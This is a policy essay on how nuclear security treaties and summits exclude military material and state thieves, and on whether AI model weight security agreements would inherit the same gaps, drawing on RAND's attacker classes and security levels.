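# The exclusion of military nuclear material and state adversaries from nuclear security cooperation, and whether AI weight security could copy it

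## What nuclear security covers, and what the theft of AI model weights would mean

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts involving nuclear material and facilities. Governments have cooperated on it since the 1970s, but that cooperation mostly leaves out nuclear material in military hands and theft or attack by rival governments. Military stocks make up about 83% of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material, according to *Improving the security of all nuclear materials* (2016), a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) and two partner centres.

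AI companies and governments now have a comparable problem with model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Criminals and terrorists might want to steal them, but the most capable thieves are state intelligence services, and those same states would have to sign any agreement to protect weights.

### Weapons-usable material

The two materials that can be used in a nuclear weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor are highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium. HEU is uranium with at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction; natural uranium has about 0.7%. Reactors create plutonium inside their fuel, and a chemical plant must separate it out before it can be used in a weapon. No terrorist group has ever had the industrial facilities to make either material, but a group could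 steal it instead.

The theft would not have to be large. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. Its 2022 safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (HEU). Eight kilograms of plutonium metal takes up about half a litre.

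Neither number is a minimum, because both allow for losses in manufacturing. Moore notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025) that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore explains that adopting that figure would require IAEA inspectors to visit about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money.

Once somebody has the material, the remaining work can go quickly. The IAEA estimates that it takes seven to ten days to turn plutonium or HEU metal into finished bomb components, and one to three weeks if the starting material is an oxide or similar compound. But those estimates assume that the workshops exist, the processes have been tested and the rest of the bomb is ready. Those conditions fit a state with a weapons programme far better than a terrorist group.

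### Security, safeguards and the gap between them

Safeguards are international inspections to check that a state is not diverting its own civilian nuclear material to weapons, so the suspect is the government that holds the material. In nuclear security, that government guards the material against thieves and saboteurs, who may well be employees. In *Comparison Between Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security*, Larsen, Crawford and Gibbs describe the "actor" in safeguards as the state, and the actor in nuclear security as a person or group "not acting under the lawful authority of any State".

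Detecting diversion by a state and catching a thief require different accounting. A government with a secret weapons programme needs kilograms and has time, so IAEA inspectors aim to notice a missing significant quantity within months. Plant guards want to know about missing grams while they can still catch the thief. So operators divide a site into many small accounting areas, require two people to be present for sensitive work, and put radiation detectors at the exits. IAEA inspectors can treat a whole site as one area because they only need to report on what the state has done. Larsen and colleagues warn that some governments wrongly assume that accounts good enough for the inspectors are good enough to catch a thief.

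A government that steals from another government fits neither description, because the state that lost the material has not diverted it and the thief is not a non-state actor. Fences and guards still stop some foreign agents as well as some criminals. If the thief has accepted comprehensive safeguards, under which the IAEA looks for undeclared material anywhere in the country, inspectors might also find the stolen material. But those safeguards do not cover the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, which only offer the IAEA a list of facilities to choose from, or Israel, which never joined the treaty.

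Israel has long been suspected of obtaining HEU from a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) made reactor fuel there, some of it for the US Navy, from HEU leased from the government. In early 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US nuclear authority, found a shortfall during a routine inventory. A year later its auditors put the cumulative shortfall at 178 kg of uranium-235 and could not explain 93.8 kg of it, nearly four significant quantities.

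Mattson tells this story in *The NUMEC Affair*, an introduction to the declassified records. Commission staff conceded in 1966 that their accounting system rested on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might miss a deliberate diversion. That June, FBI agents interviewed NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, about the firm's joint venture with Israel's atomic energy commission but not about the missing uranium. CIA officials later concluded that the uranium had gone to Israel's weapons programme. Glenn Seaborg, a former chairman of the US commission, wrote in his diary in 1978 that the CIA had found HEU traceable to the United States near Israel's Dimona nuclear complex.

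None of this proves a theft. NUMEC attributed the missing material to processing losses, and the Justice Department never prosecuted Shapiro. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported that investigators saw no meaningful match between the Dimona traces and the Apollo plant, though Mattson disputes this. Although Mattson argues in his book that the uranium went to Israel, he calls the evidence strong but not incontrovertible. Certainty is hard to reach while the CIA withholds so much of its file.

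Gilinsky, in *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored*, has no doubt that it was theft by Israel. He complains that the United States failed to react, much as people hesitate to report a friend's crime. The records partly fit that reading, since FBI director J. Edgar Hoover halted the bureau's investigation in 1969. Mattson raises a more ordinary possibility, that prosecutors could not have used the FBI's warrantless wiretaps in court.

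### The two exclusions

The military exclusion is the rule or practice that keeps military material outside an agreement's scope. Military material means weapons-usable material outside civilian use, including warheads, submarine fuel, reserves, and stocks that a government has declared excess but has not yet destroyed or moved to civilian use. The IAEA publishes guidance on securing civilian material, but IISS found no explicit equivalent for military material, which states protect as they see fit. IISS challenges the usual defence of the exclusion, that armed forces guard their own property well, by listing insider threats, protester break-ins, thefts and armed attacks. Some of its examples come from civilian sites, however, and show only that similar weaknesses could exist at military ones.

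The state-adversary exclusion is the rule or practice that keeps theft or attack by governments outside an agreement's scope.

The two exclusions are separate, though people often confuse them. The military exclusion depends on what the thief takes, and the state-adversary exclusion depends on who the thief is. If a gang bribed a sailor to take reactor fuel from a naval depot, only the military exclusion would hinder cooperation, whereas if a foreign intelligence service stole plutonium from a civilian plant, only the state-adversary exclusion would. The Apollo uranium, supposing Israel did take it, arguably falls under both, because a private company held it and part of the company's work was for navy reactors. Removing one exclusion would not remove the other, so governments could extend a treaty to every warhead and still limit it to threats from terrorists.

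A military exclusion for AI would leave out models that armed forces or intelligence agencies run for themselves. Most leading models would probably stay in scope, since private companies train them. The state-adversary exclusion is harder to apply to AI.

### What a thief gets with the weights

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting an enormous set of numbers until the model does well on the data. The final numbers are the weights, and they hold whatever the model has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organisation RAND based partly on interviews with security and AI experts, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The resulting weights are stored as a file some terabytes in size.

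Owners who don't publish that file keep it on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Customers send questions and receive answers without getting access to the weights, so the owner can monitor how people use the model, block some requests and close accounts. These restrictions matter for the most capable models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

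A thief with the file can ignore the owner's terms. RAND lists only two other things the thief needs, which are computing power and the model's architecture. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power to run the model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The architecture is the structure the weights fit into. It is harder to keep secret than the weights, and it may be possible to work out from them. The thief can then run the model on machines the owner cannot see, without any filters the owner ran alongside it. The model will still refuse requests that the owner trained it to refuse, but the thief can keep training it until it stops refusing.

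Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up report, that a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, while a weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability". A state can exploit both, but a terrorist group could do little with the method, so an agreement aimed at non-state thieves has good reason to start with weights.

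Stealing weights also differs from stealing nuclear material because copying a file leaves the original in place. A careful enough inventory will show that 8 kg of plutonium is missing from a plant, but it won't reveal that a file has been copied. The owner also can't get the copy back. By RAND's count, at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. It refers to leaks of models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. The size of the file does help the defender, because terabytes are hard to move unnoticed and an owner can physically limit how fast data leaves the building.

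### RAND's attackers and security levels

Much of the discussion of weight security uses a scale from the same 2024 study. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, for a system that would probably stop attackers in that class.

| Attacker class | Rough scale of one operation | Examples | Matching level |
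|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with access | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
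| **OC4: state attackers begin here** | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The boundary between OC3 and OC4 roughly matches the one between non-state actors and states. RAND defines the classes by capability and names actors only as examples, so a poor government might manage no more than an OC3 operation. A private group would find it much harder to reach OC4, where the resources include legal cover and the interception of communications infrastructure. Insiders also make it harder to tell states from non-state actors. RAND's catalogue of attack methods includes bribing staff, extorting them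 and planting candidates for jobs, and a company that catches an employee copying weights may not be able to tell whether a gang or a foreign government was paying.

Defence gets much more expensive above SL3. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL4 the defender stops trusting software or general-purpose hardware at any critical point. SL5 means keeping weights on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model, and protecting them as strongly as top-secret intelligence. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts it consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder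 an OC5 operation.

An agreement modeled on nuclear security cooperation would therefore aim for something like SL3. Governments would commit to keeping weights away from criminals and terrorists, but the agreement would not cover theft by each other. Even if they could agree to this, it might not protect much, since RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable states can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year.

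## The treaties: how military material and armed forces were left out

Four international texts deal with the theft of nuclear material. The first is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980. The second is a 2005 amendment that rewrote much of the convention. Governments that have not ratified the amendment are bound only by the original, so the two versions need separate treatment. The third is the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2005. The fourth, Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004, binds every UN member.

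Both versions of the physical protection convention, the original and the 2005 amendment, exclude military material. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention (2005) and resolution 1540 (2004) include it, so they cover a stolen warhead as well as stolen reactor fuel. These two texts and the 2005 amendment all make exceptions for people who work for a government, but the wording differs and leaves it unclear whether the exceptions apply to spies.

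### The 1980 convention

Article 1 of the 1980 convention defines nuclear material by its isotopes, regardless of who owns it. But Article 2 limits the convention to material "used for peaceful purposes", according to the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM)*.

Even for civilian material, governments had few duties. They had to protect it to a fixed standard only during international transport. When the most sensitive category of material was stored along the route, for example, they had to keep it in a guarded area that only vetted people could enter, with the guards in close contact with a response force. For material that stayed within a country, the duties covered the response to theft or a credible threat of it. Governments had to make theft a crime, prosecute or extradite suspects, and help the victim state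 recover the material if it asked.

Military material appears only in the preamble, where the parties recognise the importance of protecting it, "understanding that such material is and will continue to be accorded stringent physical protection". A preamble records what the parties had in mind but creates no duties. So governments with nuclear weapons gave an assurance about their own conduct, and the other parties got no reports or visits to check it.

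The 1980 convention contains no clause about armed forces. Article 7 requires every party to make "a theft or robbery of nuclear material" a crime, and it has no exception for soldiers or spies.

### What the 2005 amendment changed

Austria and 24 co-sponsors proposed the amendment. By January 2005, a majority of the parties, 55, had asked for a conference to consider it, according to the IAEA's *Final Act*. The conference adopted the text that July. Two-thirds of the parties then had to ratify it, and it did not enter into force until 8 May 2016, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*.

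The amendment filled most of the gap for civilian material. Its text, in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005), requires governments to guard civilian material at home as well as in transit, and to protect civilian facilities against sabotage. They must also apply twelve general principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", such as basing security on a current evaluation of the threat. The amendment also added smuggling and sabotage to the convention's list of crimes.

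The same amendment made the previously implied military exclusion explicit. Under Article 2, paragraph 5, the convention "shall not apply to nuclear material used or retained for military purposes". The word "retained" covers reserves as well as material in weapons. This matters because, according to IISS, active warheads contain only 13% of the world's weapons-usable material, a small part of the military total. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers stocks that a government has declared excess. The government arguably no longer retains them for military purposes, but they may still be in a weapons plant.

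The location matters because paragraph 5 also excludes any nuclear facility that contains military material. If this clause had been in force in 1965, the Apollo plant's navy work would have put the whole site outside the convention's security rules. Stealing civilian uranium from the plant would arguably still have been a crime under the convention.

In the preamble, the parties had previously recognised the "importance" of protecting military material. They now recognised that protecting it "is a responsibility of the State possessing" it, and repeated the assurance that such material gets stringent protection.

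Paragraph 4(b) of the same article deals with people. It has two halves:

- The convention does not govern the activities of "armed forces during an armed conflict" where the law of war already governs them.
- Nor does it govern what "the military forces of a State" do "in the exercise of their official duties", in so far as other rules of international law apply.

Two more subparagraphs limit the effect. Under 4(c), the convention does not authorise force against peaceful nuclear facilities, and under 4(d) it does not make unlawful acts lawful.

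Unlike paragraph 5, paragraph 4(b) leaves the material and the site in scope. The convention still covers a civilian reactor that foreign troops occupy.

### Who wanted the exclusions, and why

The best public explanation of the exclusion comes from the United States, which led the initiative behind the amendment, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Amendment to the Convention on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2008). At a hearing in May 2008, Senator Richard Lugar asked why there was "a military exclusion provision at all". Patricia McNerney of the State Department passed the question to Richard Douglas of the Defense Department. The transcript is in the committee's *International Convention for Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (2008).

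Douglas replied that the United States wanted to keep "complete flexibility". His department feared that others might misuse the treaty "to obstruct or interfere with military activity". He was arguing that other governments should have no legal means to constrain what armed forces do, whereas the preamble's defence is that armed forces guard their nuclear material well.

In a written answer to Senator Joe Biden, McNerney said everyone had understood "peaceful purposes" to leave out military programmes, so paragraph 5 only spelled out what was already implicit. But during the negotiations several countries tried to "weaken further this language", some of them by explicitly including military material and facilities. By her account, the negotiators responded by writing the exclusion into the text, to avoid any risk to national security.

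This is one delegation's account, and McNerney did not name the countries or say how hard they pushed. There is little sign that they kept pushing. The Dutch government's treaty record, the Verdragenbank's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, lists declarations or objections from sixteen parties, and none of them complains about paragraph 5.

Biden raised a practical drawback of the exclusion by asking whether other parties would have to help recover plutonium if thieves took it from a military store and carried it abroad. McNerney confirmed that they would not, although they could choose to. The committee expected the United States to help in such a case if doing so "would not compromise U.S. national security". A country with a large military stock might well want more than voluntary help from its neighbours, but by insisting on the exclusion it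 gave up its claim to their help.

The committee also said the armed-forces clause made explicit something implicit in 1980, which is less convincing. The 1980 limit to peaceful purposes plainly excluded military material, but nothing in the original text excluded soldiers. The better argument is that counterterrorism treaties are about private criminals, and that nobody in 1980 expected to use one to prosecute another country's army. Negotiators copied the explicit clause from the 1997 Terrorist Bombings Convention into both of the 2005 treaties.

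Several governments then issued declarations stating how they interpreted the clause. The United States declared that riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence" are not armed conflict, so people who commit them cannot claim the exemption. It also declared that the exemption covers civilians who direct military operations or who support them under formal military command. Singapore's declaration used almost the same words.

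Türkiye and Pakistan worried that an insurgent group might claim to be "armed forces" under the first half of paragraph 4(b), which uses that term without adding "of a State". Both declared that the clause gives no new status to any group other than a state's own forces, and Pakistan added that counterterrorism operations do not count as armed conflict. At the Senate hearing, McNerney also argued that al-Qaeda did not qualify as armed forces, because its members wore no uniforms and ignored the laws of war.

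Azerbaijan and Armenia went further and refused to apply the convention to each other at all. Azerbaijan did so when it ratified in 2016, citing the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh, and Armenia responded by doing the same. The exclusions for military material and armed forces did not require this refusal, which ruled out cooperation under the convention even against ordinary thieves of civilian material.

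### The Nuclear Terrorism Convention

Russia proposed the original draft of the International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism in 1998, according to the Atomic Archive website's summary of the treaty. Presidents Bush and Putin signed it the day it opened for signature in September 2005.

The definitions in the *2005 International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (Centre for International Law, 2005) do not separate civilian from military material and facilities. "Nuclear material" covers the usual list of isotopes and is not limited to material used for peaceful purposes. A "device" includes any nuclear explosive device, and a "nuclear facility" includes reactors on ships, including submarines. Article 8 requires governments to "make every effort" to protect all kinds of radioactive material.

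The convention criminalizes a narrower range of acts. Possessing nuclear material is an offence only if the person does so unlawfully and intends to kill, injure or cause substantial damage. Demanding it by force or a credible threat is also an offence, with no further intent required. Helping a group is an offence if the helper shares its criminal aim or knows what it intends. But someone who steals plutonium to sell, without using force or threats and without knowing what the buyer wants it for, commits no offence under the convention.

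Neither convention therefore makes plain theft of military nuclear material a crime. The physical protection convention criminalizes plain theft but does not cover military material, and the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, which does cover it, does not criminalize plain theft.

The treaty does help states recover stolen material. Under Article 18, a government that seizes material after an offence must return it once legal proceedings are over, normally to the state that owns it or the state from which it was stolen. This also applies to military material, provided there was an offence.

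Article 4 excludes armed forces, in the same two-part wording as the amended physical protection convention. The State Department explained why in an analysis within the White House's *International Convention for Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), the package that President Bush sent to the Senate. It wrote that excluding the official activities of military forces "was an important U.S. objective", and that the negotiators made the exclusion explicit, though some might have thought it implicit, because the offences in Article 2 overlap with things that armed forces do.

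The crew of a missile submarine possess nuclear devices and must be ready to kill people with them, so without the exclusion they would have to rely on the word "unlawfully" to avoid committing an offence. Under Article 4, the convention also cannot be interpreted as addressing whether states may lawfully use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed governments could probably accept a treaty covering all nuclear material, including warheads, only because it excluded their own forces. The State Department recorded that the United States and other nuclear powers also defeated an attempt to make dumping radioactive waste an offence.

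### Resolution 1540 and what governments reported

The Security Council can bind all UN members at once, without waiting for ratifications, and it did so for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in *2004 United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004). The United States drafted the resolution. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*, the five permanent members, all of them nuclear-armed, debated the draft for months before the ten elected members saw it. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, says the resolution began as a broad initiative against proliferation and became a narrower code of conduct acceptable to the five.

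Two of the main paragraphs of UN Security Council Resolution 1540 apply only to non-state actors. The first bars governments from supporting non-state actors that seek nuclear weapons, and the second requires governments to pass laws forbidding them to make, acquire or possess such weapons. A footnote defines non-state actors as those acting without a state's lawful authority, so the two paragraphs don't cover someone who steals on a government's official orders.

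Paragraph 3 is broader. It obliges governments to "account for and secure" nuclear weapons and related materials in production, use, storage or transport, and to protect them physically. It does not distinguish between civilian and military use or specify who the thief might be. A government that secures its plutonium as required is therefore also protecting it from foreign agents, even though the Council's stated concern was terrorism. Of the four texts, only this one puts a firm duty on governments to guard their warheads.

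The standard is weak because measures need only be "appropriate" and "effective", and each government decides what those words mean. The Council set up a committee to receive reports, and by 2016, 176 countries had submitted them. IISS reviewed the reports from nuclear-armed states to see what they disclosed about military material.

| Country | What it told the committee about protecting military material |
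|---|---|
| United States | Directives on securing nuclear weapons, vetting of the people who handle them, and transport by specially trained officers (2004); further Energy Department rules (2014) |
| United Kingdom | The same rigour as for civilian material, military police at military sites, and site security in line with the IAEA's civilian recommendations (2013) |
| China | Accounting and protection for civilian operations; a reference to 1987 regulations, without saying whether they cover military material |
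| Russia | Material "securely protected using modern technology", under 1997 rules of unstated scope |
| France | Rules for "all" nuclear installations, without saying whether that includes military ones |
| Pakistan, India, Israel | No distinction between civilian and military material |
| North Korea | No report |

Only the United States and Britain clearly described how they protect military stocks. As a result, other governments have learned very little about most weapons-usable material, although states have a binding duty to protect all of it. The other states' vagueness does not show poor security, and Israel, which has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, could hardly report on military material without acknowledging them. In 2015 the Fissile Materials Working Group, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, proposed that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states agree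 on a form for reporting on military material. Some governments instead tried to use the communiqués of the Nuclear Security Summits.

### Four thefts

Four hypothetical cases show how the treaties apply together. In the first, an armed gang steals fuel from a civilian reactor. In the second, a guard smuggles plutonium out of a weapons plant. In the third, foreign intelligence officers steal plutonium from a civilian plant. In the fourth, foreign soldiers seize a nuclear power station.

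| Theft | 1980 convention | Amended convention | Nuclear Terrorism Convention | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang robs a civilian reactor | Applies to prosecution and recovery | Applies, and the state must guard the reactor | Usually applies if the case crosses borders | Applies |
| Guard steals from a weapons plant | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies only if the guard means harm or knowingly helps a group that does | Applies |
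| Foreign intelligence officers steal from a civilian plant | Appears to apply | In doubt | Rarely applies, since it usually needs intent to harm | Requires the plant to be secure; does not treat the thieves as non-state actors |
| Foreign soldiers seize a power station | No exception for soldiers, but the US reads one in | Does not govern the soldiers' conduct | Does not govern the soldiers' conduct | Requires the plant to be secure; does not treat the soldiers as non-state actors |

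These treaties were written for thefts by criminal gangs. But most of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention does not apply under Article 3 if the crime happens in one country, the culprits and victims are its nationals, and no other country has grounds for jurisdiction. Its rules on sharing information still apply, because a local gang may have foreign customers.

The guard is a more troubling case, because an insider at a weapons plant could reach far more material than a gang could carry out of most reactors. Even if he is a soldier, the armed-forces clause does not protect him, because stealing is not an official duty. But paragraph 5 does protect him. If he sells to a stranger for cash and the plutonium turns up abroad, neither version of the physical protection convention obliges the other country to prosecute him, extradite him or send the material back. Resolution 1540 requires his own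 government to guard the plutonium properly and all governments to act against trafficking in it, but it has no procedure for extraditing him.

Soldiers seizing a nuclear plant are the clearest of the state cases. The 1980 convention covers nuclear material but not facilities, so at most it could treat their taking of the fuel as robbery. The amended convention and the Nuclear Terrorism Convention leave the actions of armed forces during an armed conflict to the law of war. Russian troops tested that arrangement in 2022 when they seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station.

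It is less clear whether the clause exempts spies, because it covers "military forces" and many spies are civilians. The amended physical protection convention does not define "military forces". The Nuclear Terrorism Convention defines them as armed forces whose main purpose is national defence or security, plus people who support them under their "formal command, control and responsibility". The American declaration on the amendment uses nearly the same definition. These definitions would normally exclude a CIA officer, because the CIA is a civilian agency, but include an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

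Read literally, the amended convention treats the CIA officer as an ordinary thief but may exempt the GRU officer for doing the same thing. The GRU officer's exemption holds only to the extent that other international rules govern what he did, and lawyers disagree about whether any rules govern spying in peacetime. The negotiators probably did not intend any of this. They took the wording from a treaty about bombings, where the government employees of concern were soldiers.

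Winning the legal argument would not help the victim state much either. If its police caught the officers, it could prosecute them under its own law without any treaty, unless they had diplomatic immunity, which the amended convention leaves intact. If the officers got home, the convention would require the same government that ordered the theft to extradite them or put them on trial.

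## The Nuclear Security Summits and the attempt to include military stocks

The 2005 amendment took almost eleven years to come into force. While countries were still ratifying it, the United States tried a faster approach, inviting heads of government to a meeting and asking them to bring commitments. President Barack Obama called for the effort in a 2009 speech in Prague, and four Nuclear Security Summits followed, in Washington (2010), Seoul (2012), The Hague (2014) and Washington again (2016).

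The White House invited 46 countries to the first summit, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that former US senator Sam Nunn co-founded. They included India, Israel and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. So most of the governments with military material attended, and NTI became the main campaigner for getting them to discuss that material.

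### What the leaders promised

Each summit ended with a communiqué, a legally nonbinding statement that the leaders adopted by consensus. All four communiqués affirmed that governments have a "fundamental responsibility" to secure all their nuclear material, including the material in weapons. The White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016) has the last version of this sentence. Like the preamble to the amended convention, the sentence contained no commitment that other governments could check.

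Countries made their specific promises separately, either individually as "house gifts" or, from 2012, in joint statements that diplomats called "gift baskets". IISS found that all the specific commitments in these documents applied to civilian material.

Those commitments got results. At the last summit Obama said that governments had collected 3.8 tonnes of nuclear material, enough for 150 bombs, from 50 facilities in 30 countries. The Center for Public Integrity's *Obama’s nuclear security summits end with unfinished work* (2016) reports that fourteen countries and Taiwan had given up their HEU and plutonium. The tonnage understates the achievement, since a few kilograms in a badly guarded research reactor may be easier to steal than anything in a weapons plant. But 3.8 tonnes is only about 0.2% of the world's weapons-usable material.

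The organisers had chosen to concentrate on civilian material. A fact sheet from the 2014 summit, quoted in The Intercept's *Obama’s Nuclear Security Summit Neglects 98 Percent of the World’s Bomb-Ready Uranium*, called military stocks "a sensitive issue" and warned that discussing them could get in the way of results on civilian material.

### The joint statement that failed

After the summit in The Hague, NTI set up a study group of former military and security officials from China, France, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Nunn chaired it with the former British defence secretary Des Browne and Richard Lugar, who as a senator had questioned the military exclusion in 2008. The group's report, Lugar and Bieniawski's *Bridging the Military Nuclear Materials Gap*, came out in November 2015. Its 25 recommendations included independent oversight of military sites and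 publishing the findings of security investigations.

NTI also asked governments with military nuclear material to sign a joint statement at the 2016 summit. Each would reaffirm that protecting the material was important and describe what it was doing to protect it. No government would have to admit inspectors or publish figures.

IISS reports that the Obama administration tried and failed to build support for a joint statement. NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016) notes that several countries "were unwilling to sign even this modest statement" but does not name them.

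The national statements at the summit give some clues. Ratz and Roth (2016), in *Addressing Military Nuclear Materials Beyond the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit*, went through what each government had said about military material:

- The United States published a fact sheet saying that its protection of military material met or exceeded the IAEA's recommendations for civilian material.
- Britain described its accounting, its vetting of staff and its defences against cyberattack.
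- Pakistan said it had secured "all" its nuclear material, but gave no details.

The other nuclear-armed governments at the summit (China, France, India and Israel) did not raise the subject. Russia had taken part in the first three summits but stayed away from this one, and North Korea never took part.

A government that was silent at a summit did not necessarily refuse to sign. France had joined the United States and Britain in a 2014 expert exchange on the security of military sites, so it was willing to discuss the subject privately with allies.

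On the last day of the summit, the United States released figures for its national HEU stock, and Obama said it was describing its military security measures "so that other nations can improve their security and transparency as well", according to the Public Papers of the Presidents (2016). This fits what American negotiators had wanted in 2005. Because publication was voluntary and could be stopped, the United States could encourage openness without accepting any treaty duty over its own stocks.

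The summits then ended. Leaders left five action plans for bodies such as the UN and the IAEA, but none of the plans addressed military stocks. Thirty-nine countries formed a Contact Group to meet once a year alongside the IAEA's General Conference.

### How much of the stock is military

The 83% figure that campaigners used at the 2016 summit comes from NTI, whose *Building International Confidence in the Security of Military Materials* (2014) had given 85%.

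| Use | Estimate published in 2014 | Estimate published in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian programmes | 15% | 17% |
| Active warheads | 13% | 13% |
| Retired warheads awaiting dismantlement | 10% | 8% |
| Declared excess to military needs | 11% | 9% |
| Naval fuel | 7% (fuel cycle and reserve) | 13% (reserve only) |
| Other government stocks, including bulk storage | 43% | 37% |

The 2015 column adds up to 97%. The missing 3% is presumably the fuel in naval and military research reactors, which was not listed separately. The naval share probably rose because NTI sorted the material differently, since no navy could have acquired that much fuel in a year. These are outsiders' estimates, and the total is uncertain by about 140 tonnes.

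Much of the military material outside warheads sits in storage as metal, oxide or weapon parts, and in some countries civilian contractors guard it.

The Intercept's 98% is also right, but it counts only HEU. According to NTI's 2014 figures, 1,400 of the 1,440 tonnes of HEU (97%) were outside civilian programmes. Only 240 of the 495 tonnes of plutonium (48%) were, because Britain, France, Japan and others have separated large amounts from the spent fuel of power reactors. Including plutonium brings the combined share down to 85%, or 1,640 of 1,935 tonnes.

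The latest figures come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts. Its *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that the world had 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU and 140 tonnes of the plutonium were in weapons or available for them. That is 69% of the total, which looks like a big fall from 83%.

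Most of the difference comes from definitions. IPFM leaves out HEU reserved for naval reactors and material that governments have promised not to use in weapons. The military share rises to about 80% if it includes naval and other government HEU and the roughly 90 tonnes of plutonium that the United States and Russia had set aside from their weapons programmes.

Some of the promises have not lasted. Russia formally left its plutonium disposal agreement with the United States in October 2025. The United States had ended its own disposal programme in May of that year and offered the surplus plutonium to industry. If companies take it for reactor fuel, it should come under the physical protection convention as civilian material. France has said it will use material from weapons it retired in the 1990s to make new ones as necessary. That material will therefore stay outside the convention.

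### Break-ins and thefts at military sites

Nunn argued that military material should be included because thieves would not care whether material was military or civilian and would go to "the most vulnerable and least-protected location", as NTI's *Sam Nunn, Richard Lugar and Des Browne Release Recommendations* quotes him. He is obviously right about thieves, but whether this is a reason to worry about military stocks depends on how well armed forces and weapons plants guard them.

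In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States stores an estimated 400 tonnes of HEU. They cut through four fences and got past faulty cameras while guards ignored the alarms. Then they spray-painted walls and hammered at concrete until people working in the storage building heard the noise. They were inside the perimeter for about two hours according to IISS, or nearly 90 minutes according to Ratz and Roth. The Energy Department's inspector general found "troubling displays of ineptitude".

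The activists never reached the uranium, and thieves would have had to enter the building and escape with it. But people compared the site to Fort Knox, and its guards had failed against intruders who made no effort to be quiet.

Military personnel have also mishandled nuclear weapons. In 2007 a US Air Force crew in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them to Louisiana. The warheads went without their required protection for 36 hours, and nobody at the storage bunker reported them missing.

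The best evidence comes from the Russian navy, where people actually stole HEU. In 1993 thieves took two fuel rods containing 1.8 kg of uranium, enriched to 36%, from a store at the Zapadnaya Litsa naval base. Thieves also took 4.5 kg enriched to 20% from the Sevmorput shipyard, and the navy noticed only because someone had left the back door open. Most of the culprits were naval officers or contractors. Each theft involved less than a kilogram of uranium-235, far below the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg. In 1998 Russia's security service stopped a plot to steal 18.5 kg of HEU in the Chelyabinsk region, which has many weapons plants, but it has not said which site was involved.

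These cases are old, and Russia has since improved its security with American help, but some material may still be missing. Police seized HEU in Bulgaria in 1999, Paris in 2001 and Moldova in 2011, and its packaging and composition suggest it had the same source or passed through the same hands. Recent reports point to Mayak, a Russian complex that handles both civilian and military material. The seized pieces were apparently samples for buyers, and nobody outside knows how much more there was to sell.

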